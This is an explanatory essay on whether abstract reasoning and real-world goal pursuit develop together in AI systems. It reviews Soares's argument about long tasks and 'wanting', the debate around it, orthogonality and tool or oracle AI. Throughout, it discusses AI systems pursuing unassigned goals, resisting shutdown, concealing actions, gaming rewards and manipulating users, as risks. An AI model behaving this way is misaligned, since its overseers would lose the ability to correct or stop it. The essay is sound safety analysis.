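# Do abstract reasoning and real-world goal pursuit develop together in AI systems?

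## What do reasoning, planning and goal pursuit mean, and what would it be for them to be coupled?

AI systems built on language models answer self-contained questions, such as competition mathematics problems or graduate chemistry exam questions, and they also act, for example by repairing software or buying things online. Researchers disagree about how closely skill at answering questions is related to skill at acting. They also disagree about whether a system that becomes very good at reasoning will tend to pursue goals in the world, including goals that no person gave it. If so, progress in machine mathematics and science also raises the risk that a system will work against its supervisors; otherwise, developers may be able to have the reasoning without that risk.

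Part of the disagreement over whether reasoning and goal pursuit are "coupled" comes from people using the word differently, so two people can accept the same experimental results and still disagree.

### The systems

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The term has broadened over time, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to models that process computer code, images and commands to other software. Developers first *pretrain* the network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). When the network makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units.

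Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a later stage of training, matters more here. The model writes out an attempt at a problem, and a program compares its final answer with the known one. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and training aims to maximize the average reward. For computer code, the check can be a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the correct output, as the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes. The same method can apply to practical tasks such as repairing a web server, where a script requests a page from the server and gives a reward of 1 if the page loads and 0 if it doesn't.

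Developers also train models to write a *chain of thought* before answering. This intermediate text breaks the problem into steps and tries out possibilities. Writing it takes more computing power when the model is used, and it has helped most in mathematics, coding and science.

On its own, though, a model only produces text. It can write "restart the database", but other software has to run the command. This is the job of a *harness* (also called "scaffolding"), ordinary software around the model that builds the prompts, passes commands to tools, tracks the state of the task and feeds the results back for another turn, with no person guiding each step. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as an equation, agentic LLM = LLM + harness. They define an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and uses the feedback to adapt how it acts.

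### One server, three requests

We could give one model three tasks: prove a theorem about prime numbers, write a plan for restoring a failed web server, and restore the server.

The theorem requires *abstract reasoning*, which means solving a self-contained problem by inference. Everything the model needs is in the question or already in the network, the problem doesn't change while the model works on it, and a mistake only wastes time.

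Writing the plan takes *long-horizon planning*, which means working out in advance a long series of steps in which later ones depend on earlier ones. A decent plan would have the administrator check the disks, restore the last backup, replay the transactions since then and test the site before letting customers back in. The plan is about action, but writing it is still inference, and the model can do it without a harness. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists planning under "on-the-spot reasoning", next to deduction and induction, in a scheme that takes its categories from research on human intelligence. None of the scheme's ten domains tests whether a system can carry out a plan to the end when things go wrong. The nearest item is a memory test, in which the system carries out a stored procedure on cue.

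The repair requires *goal pursuit*, which means choosing actions, observing their results and adjusting so as to bring about a particular outcome. Suppose the backup is three weeks old, a command hangs, the password in the documentation expired in March, and the site takes no payments once it is back up. The model has to notice these problems, keep track of what it has already changed over perhaps hundreds of turns, and stop when the server works, which may be some time after the logs start to look normal. A model could write an excellent plan and still lose track of the task by turn 40.

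Reasoning, planning and goal pursuit overlap in places. A model searching for a proof tries one approach, finds that it fails and tries another, which is a kind of goal pursuit, though only on paper. Some writers argue that any system able to finish long, hard tasks must want the result, at least in the behaviourist sense that it steers towards one outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. Wanting in this sense doesn't require feelings. Goal pursuit also need not be long or clever, since even a thermostat does a little of it.

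The repair is a *long-horizon task*, one with many dependent steps and usually some feedback along the way. Researchers often measure the length of such a task by the time a skilled human would need, and they use this measure to calculate a model's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running scoreboard from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines the horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed with a stated probability, 50% or 80%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, testers run the model about eight times on each task, time humans on the same tasks, and fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Because the horizon is measured in human time, a model with a two-hour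 horizon may well finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

The time horizon reflects several abilities at once. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which proposed this measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, together with better logical reasoning. We therefore can't tell from a rising horizon alone whether better reasoning caused the other improvements.

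### Able and inclined

All of this concerns a model's *capability*, which is what it can do, rather than its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do when it is free to choose. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. The system can produce the best allocation, but its bias leads it to produce bad ones.

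Their mathematics shows why the two need separate measurement. A standard model of test performance gives the probability of success as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness with which success depends on the gap between them. More ability never hurts. Too much of a tendency can hurt as easily as too little, so for propensities the team multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

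P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the limits of the range that suits the task, and A rescales the peak to 1. The full version also sharpens the curve when the range is narrow. If a model can choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the $30 gamble is worth the most on average, at $15. A timid model takes the $10 instead, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. On the server, the timid model asks permission before every command, while the reckless one formats the disk.

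In tests on six model families, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted success better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. The propensities they tested were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, and would not alarm a safety researcher. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also distinguishes the two, listing a model's capabilities and its propensities as separate sources of systemic risk, according to the law firm BCLP.

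### Four meanings of "coupled"

Two abilities are coupled when a gain in one comes with, or causes, a gain in the other. This definition covers at least four claims, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Applied to the theorem and the repair | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across models | Models that prove more theorems also restore more servers | Rankings on the two kinds of task that disagree |
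| Transfer in training | Training a model on theorems alone makes it better at restoring servers | A trained copy that repairs no better than the untrained one |
| Shared computation | The same parts of the network do the work in both tasks | Parts whose removal ruins the proofs and leaves the repairs intact |
| Necessity | No system can be excellent at theorems and hopeless at repairs | One such system |

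Correlation between the two abilities is the easiest form of coupling to observe, but it is the weakest evidence that training one improves the other. A laboratory with more money can buy both more mathematics problems and more practice servers, and its models will then lead at both even if neither kind of training helps with the other task. Transfer can also exist without a positive correlation. Suppose training on theorems helps a little with server repairs, but one laboratory puts all its effort into mathematics while a rival puts its effort into agents. The first laboratory's models will then be better at theorems and worse at repairs, despite the transfer.

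Two abilities can share computation without transfer between them if pretraining has already made the shared part about as good as it will get, so that further training on theorems adds only a stock of lemmas. They can also share computation without being correlated, if something else limits one of them. METR (2026) reported that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. A model that misreads the screen will fail at a repair that depends on it, however much reasoning the repair shares with proving a theorem. Transfer without shared computation is harder to picture, but possible. Training on theorems might lengthen a model's chains of thought, and the longer chains might help it repair servers even though different parts of the network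 handle the two tasks.

Necessity is the strongest claim. Correlation, transfer and shared computation could all hold in today's models without it, because developers trained these models both to reason and to pursue goals, and we can learn little from them about models trained differently. Necessity might also be true without producing a correlation in today's models, if it applies only above a level of ability that no model has reached. A counterexample is harder to find than it appears from the table. A model without a harness can't restore a server because it has no way to act on one, so a fair test would give it the tools it needs and check whether it still fails.

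The dependence could also run in only one direction. Excellent repair almost certainly requires decent reasoning, since working out why the server failed takes inference. It is an open question whether excellent reasoning requires the ability to make repairs, or leads to it.

Each claim can also be made about propensity. Training on theorems might make a model better at restoring servers when asked without making it more likely to act on servers unprompted.

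### Goals that somebody gave, and goals that nobody did

An *assigned goal* comes from a user, an operator or a prompt, as when the administrator types "restore the server". An *unassigned goal* is one that the system's behaviour serves although nobody gave it to the system. Finding the new password is not an unassigned goal, because it is a step towards the repair. But if the model also leaves behind a hidden administrator account that the repair did not need, and does so on server after server, its behaviour serves an unassigned goal.

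An AI system can pursue a goal nobody assigned it without malice or even much intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but it used that skill to reach a place nobody had asked it to go. Other cases are borderline because the goal matches the user's wording but not her intention. For example, an administrator who wants a working server but asks for a green status page may get a green page while the server is down.

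The debate about risk centers on unassigned goals because the usual safeguards work poorly against them. When people choose the goal, they can restrict who gives orders, check the work and withdraw the order. In that case, a model's goal-directedness, meaning how fully it uses its abilities for an assigned goal, mostly affects how useful it is and to whom. When a system pursues an unassigned goal, people can no longer predict its behavior from its instructions, and the persistence that helps it get around a hung command could also help it get around a supervisor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies concealment and resistance to shutdown as possible results. It adds that capability alone is not enough to produce a loss of control, since the system would also need a "propensity to use" its capabilities against human intentions.

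An assigned goal can still be unsafe. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. By this argument, a sufficiently intelligent system with the goal of keeping the server up forever would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. However, the argument assumes an agent that already has a final goal about the future.

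### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Bostrom's better-known claim from the same paper, the *orthogonality thesis*, doesn't answer the question of coupling either. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. A brilliant agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whether or not the end is sensible. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He limits the thesis in a footnote to what is logically possible, which leaves open how hard it would be to give a real system any particular goal.

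Every point on that graph represents a system with a goal, so the orthogonality thesis neither rules out nor predicts a system that is excellent at proving theorems but pursues no goal. The thesis is compatible with coupling, because every very intelligent system might have some goal even if that goal could be anything. It is also compatible with some very intelligent systems having arbitrary goals and others having none. A critic might reject orthogonality because they believe that sufficiently intelligent agents come to see what is right and act on it, but that still leaves open whether something could be intelligent without being an agent.

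Much of the argument over the orthogonality thesis concerns how freely levels of intelligence and goals can be combined. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, nearly any pair of intelligence and goal is compatible in any environment, while in the weak version, nearly any pair is compatible in at least one environment. The paper's counterexamples apply only to the strong version.

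*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) bears more directly on coupling. It responds to Müller and Cannon's claim that general intelligence includes skills beyond finding means to ends. The paper argues that it is hard to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. Even if that is right, a skill can serve a goal that its possessor does not have, just as the written plan for the server can help anyone who reads it.

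A biological objection to the orthogonality thesis would also bear on coupling. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), stories of a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. What an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If the same were true of trained networks, they would acquire values as they learned to reason, which would be a problem for both the orthogonality thesis and anyone hoping to build a reasoner without goals. But a model that learns by predicting text and matching answers has never had to find food or avoid a predator, so the objection needs some further reason to think that this kind of training ties learning to values as the need to survive did in animals.

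## Does solving hard problems require pursuing goals?

Unlike animals, a network trained on text did not have to act to survive. The best-known argument for a necessary link between reasoning and goal pursuit is meant to apply despite this difference. Its defenders think that sufficiently hard problems demand goal pursuit, so any system that can solve them will pursue goals, however it was produced. The leading defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. Researchers have not settled the matter, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists whether general intelligence needs internally generated goals among the field's most contested questions.

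### One ability for astrophysics and everything else

In 2023, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, set out a starting premise, that general reasoning is one broad ability. He notes that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, although evolution never selected anyone for skill at either. Brains evolved to solve other problems, and the result happened to work for all the sciences at once. If general reasoning were a bundle of separate skills, he argues, it would be hard to explain why humans can do astrophysics.

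He contrasts this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go very well but can only consider positions on the board. He grants that engineers might in principle build a narrow system that performs open-heart surgery in a messy, ordinary operating room, or that matches scientists in a single field, without the ability to reason about every science. But he expects them to find a general reasoner first, as evolution did.

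The argument needs this premise to connect proving theorems with repairing servers. If both depend on the same ability, a laboratory can't improve one without improving the other. But the human case only shows that one kind of brain can do both. It doesn't show that every system able to do science must use an all-purpose ability, as Bensinger's concession about narrow systems makes clear. Our ancestors were also already pursuing food and mates when they became good at reasoning, so the human case tells us little about whether a system that learned science first would come to pursue goals.

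### Steering through surprises

Soares supplied the central step in the argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Some people had observed that language models did not seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares answered that the models of the day were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that this weakness and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

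In a large and partly hidden world, plans keep running into obstacles. To finish a long task, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and then return to pursuing the same outcome. Suppose the model repairing the web server finds that a password has expired and redesigns the company's password policy, then finds that the backup is three weeks old and starts building a better backup system. It could do sensible work all day and never get the site running again, because it doesn't return to the repair after each obstacle.

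Soares calls this steady return to one outcome "wanting" in the behaviourist sense. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, we don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares makes a stronger claim in his post than the correlation in its title. He says that imagining AI succeeding at long tasks without more wanting means imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise", and he finds the connection almost tautological. He treats wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program that wins whatever moves its opponent makes is steering the board towards checkmate, so it already wants something in his sense, though not very much.

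In the comments under the post, a reader objected to the chess example. If you flip the board over or swap the pieces in the middle of a game, the chess program does nothing to stop you, because it doesn't represent the game as something happening in the real world. So either chess programs want to win, and we can't predict from a system's wanting how it will behave outside its game, or they don't, and a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting. Soares's point that wanting comes in degrees partly answers this objection. The program can deal with any obstacle that a legal move can create and with no others, which suggests that the variety of obstacles matters more than the length of the task. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith had found a similar case, the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, hard to classify. AlphaStar carries out flexible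 strategies over long stretches of play, but he considered it an open question how close the program comes to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting on them.

Definitions based on behaviour can also be so broad that they exclude nothing. As another commenter pointed out, any sequence of actions maximizes some scoring rule if we can choose the rule afterwards, so everything "acts as if it is maximizing something". Soares's definition is stricter because it requires comparing what a system does from different starting points. It excludes, for example, a rock that rolls downhill and stops in the first ravine.

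### From thermostats to beavers

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the argument in chapter 3 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in the accompanying online material. The introduction to that material, *Learning to Want*, makes the milder claim that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to" make them want things.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* uses three medical problems, in order of difficulty, to consider how hard a problem must be before solving it requires pursuing goals. Alzheimer's disease might turn out to have a fairly simple drug treatment, which an AI with good intuitions about drugs could find without much persistence. Cancer seems more likely to require a deep understanding of large parts of human biology, though the page says it is hard to be sure. Ageing is the only problem for which the page says with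 some confidence that the AI would have to be dogged and strategic. These are guesses about problems that nobody has solved. The page also cites the behaviour of OpenAI's o1 model in a security test as an early sign of such drive, but that episode is evidence about the effects of training, not about what hard problems require.

*The Road to Wanting* explains why a general method for reaching outcomes tends to work better than a stock of fixed responses. A driver who has memorized a list of turns can make only one journey, while a driver who has learned the street map can plan routes she has never driven. A thermostat's fixed responses keep a house between 70 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit in all sorts of weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67, it will run the heater forever because it can't detect that the heater isn't helping.

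Yudkowsky and Soares next consider the digger wasp, which drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it outside while she inspects the burrow, then comes out to fetch it. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported that he could make her repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. A beaver, which has a far larger brain, can probably treat a leak in its dam as something to fix by whatever means work, and look for different twigs if the first ones are rotten. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, well before any animal reached human intelligence, each improvement in predicting consequences and searching for useful actions helped animals overcome more obstacles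 and made their behaviour look more like wanting.

It is a plausible account of why animals plan. But natural selection acted on how each creature's behavior turned out in the world, and none of these creatures resembles a system that kept improving at answering questions. It is also hard to tell from behavior alone whether something wants an outcome or follows a good set of rules. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the more adaptable wasp may only have been following a slightly higher-level rule about skipping steps. A researcher interviewed for *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) said it was really hard to distinguish real goal-directedness from learned heuristics in AI systems, and the review found little evidence of goal-directedness in the systems of that time.

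### Why nobody can write the whole plan in advance

If a model can write a plan without acting on it, perhaps we could ask for a complete plan and carry it out ourselves. In an earlier discussion, which a participant quoted in the thread, Soares answered that for any task with enough surprises, the complete plan is too big to write.

Suppose a biologist wants a plan for 20 experiments, one after another, each with 10 possible results. The plan has to name the first experiment. It then needs an instruction for each of the 10 results, another for each of the 100 combinations of results after the second experiment, and so on up to the last:

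1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10¹⁹ = (10²⁰ − 1)/9 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ instructions.

The series can turn out in 10²⁰ different ways. At one byte for each instruction, the plan would fill about 11 million one-terabyte drives, and the biologist would use only 20 of the instructions. A reasoner that reads each result before choosing the next experiment makes only those 20 decisions. Soares therefore describes reasoners as a way of compressing plans. The plan can then include the instruction "do some science and digest the actual results" and leave out all the results that never happen.

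He adds that even with enough memory, time would be a problem. A surprising result can force a scientist to rethink the concepts she started with. A complete plan would have to include that rethinking for every possible surprise, including alternative theories of physics that would never be needed. So a system asked for such a plan would either fail, return a plan that includes the instruction "run a reasoner here", or ask to see the results as they come in.

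The calculation shows that something has to look at the results, but not that it has to be clever. A single rule like "If the cells die, halve the dose" handles an enormous number of branches. A reasoner is needed only for surprises that no short rule covers.

The calculation also applies less directly to abstract reasoning. One participant was inclined to accept Soares's argument for planning tasks, where the planner has to get back on track after unexpected events, but was unsure about design tasks. Proving a theorem is even less like the biologist's laboratory work. A good prover returns to the theorem after each dead end, so it may be said to want a proof in the behaviourist sense, but it has only learned to overcome mathematical obstacles.

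### The target may be the wrong one

Soares claims that a system that performs well on long tasks must be pursuing some target. He also claims, while admitting that he gives even less argument for it, that this target need not be the one the developers trained the system for or the one the user asked for. If training rewards a system for achieving X, a system that pursues several other things that happened to accompany X during training will collect the same reward. Soares thinks the system is very unlikely to end up with exactly the goal its programmers intended, and expects "a tangled web of correlates" instead.

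If he is right on both counts, developers could find out too late that they have built a system that is very good at getting past obstacles and has a goal nobody chose. It would then treat their attempts to shut it down as another obstacle. This last step relies on Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, applied to a system that learned to persist by solving engineering problems.

Human evolution is the main evidence for both claims. On persistence, Yudkowsky and Soares compare prehistoric people who actively pursued a hot meal, a sharper axe or a popular friend with people who lazed around looking at the water all day. The pursuers left more descendants, so humans came to have strong desires and keep finding new ways to satisfy them. On the mismatch between target and training, they point out that evolution in effect selected our ancestors only for how many copies of their genes they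 passed on. But humans wanted meals, warmth and company, which tended to produce descendants under the old conditions. Aliens watching early humans might have concluded that humans wanted to pass on their genes, but humans later invented birth control.

Birth control is good evidence that a selection process can produce a capable agent that wants something other than what it was selected for. We can't infer from it how often this will happen in AI training, where developers can change the rewards when they see something go wrong. Evolution is much weaker evidence that reasoning needs drives, because the two developed together in the same animals and there has never been a population of highly intelligent humans without drives to compare us with.

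Even human achievements may not depend on lasting wants. One commenter on Soares's post observed that many of their own goals form and dissolve without resistance, much as an apple pie business might open when pies are profitable and close when they aren't. Another replied that people mostly run such businesses for money, status or their families, and that those goals do persist. Both may be right about people. But an AI system might have only temporary goals, which it takes up for a task and drops when the task ends. Such goals would still satisfy Soares's argument about obstacles during the task.

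### Asking for Y instead

In a reply in the thread, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, considers a system that can reliably tell its user which action is likely to produce the most X. To test whether the system wants X, he suggests asking it the same question about Y. If it does just as well for Y, it is skilled at working out the consequences of actions, and the user decides what that skill is used for. A system with a fixed desire for X would, for example, neglect Y or quietly keep producing X.

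For the server, X could be restoring the site and Y could be taking it down permanently and wiping the disks. An administrator might have good reasons to order either. A model that carries out both orders with equal persistence works around expired passwords and hanging commands in either case, without showing any preference about whether the site exists. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) later gave a similar account of goals, in which having a goal means having made an arbitrary choice between it and its negation. Some persistent state has to keep track of that choice, and in Christiano's controllable system the prompt can be that state.

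He also charges Soares with using "want" in two senses. His complaint concerns an inference of this form:

1. An AI that completes a long task wanted the outcome, by definition.
2. An AI that wants something will undermine our tests and safety measures.
3. Therefore an AI that completes long tasks will undermine our tests and safety measures.

In the argument's first line, a model wants X if it adapts to obstacles when a user prompts it to get X. Christiano points out that we can change what such a model wants by changing the prompt. The second line requires a want that people can neither change nor detect by testing. Nobody has shown that the first kind of want turns into the second, and Christiano thinks the argument is persuasive mostly because it switches between the two meanings. Another participant made the related point that the ability to pursue a goal is a useful subroutine but need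 not be the loop that runs the whole system.

A commenter who liked Christiano's point added that a person can plan how to destroy the world without wanting to. A defender of Soares replied that this changed the question. Soares agrees that a system can achieve X without wanting X, but he doubts that it can do so without wanting anything at all. A person who answers Christiano's questions about X and Y has her own reasons for doing so. A system good enough to answer very hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and answering questions might not be the main one.

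Passing the X-and-Y test doesn't rule out a more distant goal that both answers serve. For example, a system that wanted to stay in use would have good reason to serve both X and Y well. A pass does rule out the simplest account, that getting good at X makes a system attached to X. Anyone who believes in the more distant goal then has to explain where it came from, and the obstacles on the way to X don't explain it.

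Christiano does expect more powerful systems to want things. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many situations is likely to want reward, or something that reliably went along with reward in training. He expects this tendency to grow with general competence and sees no special role for long tasks. His view and Soares's raise some of the same worries, but they differ on what to watch. On Christiano's view, models trained with reinforcement on short mathematics problems deserve attention, as do those trained on month-long projects, and each new model provides some evidence.

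### Asking again at every step

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, accepted that nobody can write the biologist's plan in advance, but he didn't see why this required a reasoner that has the result as its goal. For each of the 20 decisions, people could ask a system "Which action would maximize the expected value of X?", carry out its answer, and include the new result in the next question. The system may have no goal beyond answering the current question well.

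Greenblatt describes how one might train an AI for six-month projects. A human reviewer looks at what the AI did over one hour and rates how good those actions seem for the long-term objective. Nobody rewards the AI for how the project turned out, so it seems more likely to learn to want the reviewer's approval, or something else short-term, than a result six months away. Greenblatt acknowledges that these ratings would differ from what best achieves the objective and that the AI might therefore perform worse, though he is unsure how much worse. He also notes that training mainly on long-run results is very expensive, even when those results come after only two hours.

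Greenblatt's everyday example of long-run goals achieved through people who don't have to share them is a company. Another participant objected that people in a company have many wants, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. Greenblatt agreed, but replied that those wants may not concern the distant future, and that how far ahead they extend matters a great deal for how dangerous a system is.

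The disagreement partly depends on what we count as the system. A commenter suggested drawing a box around the language model alone, where we might find nothing that wants anything in the world. If we draw the box around the model together with the harness that keeps asking it for the next step, we may find something that steers stubbornly towards an outcome. The commenter also sketched how this could become dangerous by degrees. As tasks get harder, it pays to leave more of the obstacles to the machine, and after enough rounds of this the whole might optimize powerfully although nobody had trained a network with goals about the world. (The commenter was trying to state the other side's case and believed that strong forces work against such an outcome.)

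Bensinger argues that the danger lies in the plans themselves. If we picked at random from all the plans that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as a fast-running software copy of a human brain, he thinks executing the plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans that gather resources and remove possible threats are more likely to succeed. If so, it makes little difference whether or not the adviser has goals. But the argument depends heavily on the plans being random, and models learn from human writing and human feedback. Greenblatt's reviewer would also see each hour's work. Bensinger maintains that present methods will produce plans closer to random ones than to human ones, but that is a substantial claim about training and doesn't follow from the nature of hard problems.

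Greenblatt restricted his reply to the agents of 2023. People wrote these agents' harnesses by hand and understood why they worked, and anyone could read an agent's intermediate goals in its chain of thought. He said this reassurance would disappear if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning. Another commenter thought developers would find the gains from such training too tempting to pass up. Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage of training, so his reply is less convincing today, but it is still true in principle that a reasoner can take part in a long project one step at a time.

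### Is a controllable want still a want?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defended Soares but conceded a good deal. He wrote in the thread that wanting is a spectrum and that language models with suitable prompts and harnesses already want things to some extent. If a system visibly wants whatever it is prompted to want, he wrote, "that would be super safe, but it would still count as wanting things." He noted that Soares's title does not mention hidden or uncontrollable wants. He proposed first establishing that success at long tasks correlates with wanting, then asking whether people will be able to see and control the wants of future systems. Much of his hope for a technical solution lay in keeping chains of thought readable and faithful to the model's reasoning.

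Kokotajlo did not endorse the idea that any capability without wanting would be extremely surprising, and he doubted that Soares did. In reply, Christiano quoted the sentence about a contradiction. Greenblatt then said that if Kokotajlo's reading was correct, it would be better to show people examples of language-model agents achieving goals and warn them that more competent agents would be increasingly frightening if they wanted something that conflicted with what humans want. Kokotajlo answered that he already told people almost exactly that.

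By then they disagreed about little except Soares's wording. But Kokotajlo's reading preserves the claim by requiring very little for a system to count as wanting something. If a thermostat wants things a little and a prompted model wants them more, then systems that finish long tasks clearly want things too, and an experiment is unlikely to show otherwise.

Christiano had asked at the outset for a task that AI could not do before it became "want-y", and suspected that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research and development ten times faster. One participant replied that an AI that made research ten times faster on its own would certainly have wants at least as strong as a human's. Another said that an AI that reliably negotiates trades on its own behalf, and not as anyone's proxy, will clearly want what it trades for. This seems right, but such an AI by definition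 has a goal that nobody assigned it, so the example doesn't show whether competence would produce one.

One critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore, and, if so, an 85% chance that an AI as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Someone replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about "tool-like", which nobody knew how to measure. Without a measure, we couldn't infer from even an excellent AI-written novel whether the AI wanted anything. Someone else asked why an AI's ability to do longer tasks should count as evidence of wanting, since nobody infers desires from an autopilot flying longer in worse weather.

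### Granting the link and denying the danger

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed Soares's post when LessWrong was choosing its best writing of 2023. He thought its central point was correct, important and not at all new. In his example, someone worried about AI risk might be relieved that language models don't try hard to accomplish long-term goals on their own. An investor who wants an AI that can found and run a company is disappointed by the same limitation and pays people to fix it. To the extent that they succeed, the relief is no longer justified. Byrnes sees the same relation between an AI that finds unconventional solutions, which people admire, and one that games its reward, which they don't.

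Byrnes denies that catastrophe follows, and describes some ways to avoid it. An AI could want both to achieve a long-term goal and to act with integrity, as people can, and if its desire for integrity is strong enough, that desire will prevail when the two conflict. Developers might also design the AI's desire for the goal so that it doesn't extend to new situations in which the AI would benefit from betraying its supervisors. He thinks this idea is sound in principle but doubts that known methods for it are practical. Finally, people could keep humans involved and decline to build AIs that pursue long-term goals autonomously, whatever the commercial pressure. Soares discusses none of these options, and Byrnes voted against including the post.

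The first of these alternatives fits Soares's own account surprisingly well. Persistence explains how a system gets past an expired password, but not why it would treat an administrator's order to stop as another obstacle, unless restoring the server is its only goal. People with demanding careers, for example, are persistent but still leave their work when a fire alarm sounds.

### Which kind of coupling does this establish?

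Soares argues that solving hard problems requires pursuing goals, and he is right in a narrow sense. No system can reliably finish long tasks in an unpredictable world unless something in the model or the harness around it keeps steering back towards the outcome. But this is true largely by definition, because pursuing a goal is most of what we mean by succeeding at a long task. An assigned goal that lasts only until the task is done, such as getting a server running, would meet this requirement.

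The argument applies to server repairs as well as theorems only if Bensinger is right that general reasoning is one ability. His premise is a claim about shared computation. The main evidence for it comes from a single species, and only experiments on AI systems can show whether it is true of them. The argument also doesn't establish that skills transfer in training, because even if long tasks require goal pursuit, a model may not learn it from practicing short proofs. Nor does the argument predict that the models with the best mathematics scores will also be the best at repairs. The history of birth control shows that selection can produce goals that nobody assigned, but not how likely such goals are in a system that learned to reason by other means.

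## Can a system be built to reason well without acting on goals?

Long tasks may need something to keep steering towards an outcome, but a person or a short program that anyone can read could do that, while a model that doesn't pursue the outcome itself does the reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this arrangement can last as models improve. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of their 2025 book, identifies an unstated premise in the book that nobody can soon build an AI smarter than humans without also giving it the ability to form and pursue long-term goals.

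The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about this premise. People who are less alarmed tend to picture a much better ChatGPT that answers questions honestly and has no other goals. The reviewer says the book barely argues for the premise, but doesn't claim the premise is false. This criticism seems fair. The third chapter argues that hard tasks demand persistence, but a system could be very persistent in working on the question in front of it without having any long-term plans.

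### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. A *tool AI*, as he called it, uses a data set to calculate which action would maximize a quantity the user chooses, then displays that action with its likely effects and some alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can keep calculation separate from execution, and that in most software they already do. Google Maps has no goal that it could advance by tricking a driver who prefers another route. For the failed web server, a tool would display a command and the administrator would decide whether to run it.

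Bostrom describes a similar system, an *oracle*, which may be far more intelligent than people but only answers questions. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarizes Bostrom's worries that an oracle might lead its users to ask easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. Both worries assume that the oracle aims to improve its record over many questions. A system that only works out the answer to the current question would not have that reason to influence its users or the world.

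A system built as a tool can also end up pursuing goals in more ordinary ways. Users who trust the tool stop checking it, and the summary they read may leave out a drawback that matters to them, as the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out. The tool's calculation may also contain a planner, and a good enough planner may arrive at intermediate goals that nobody wanted. Gwern thought this was mostly theoretical until seeing how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent.

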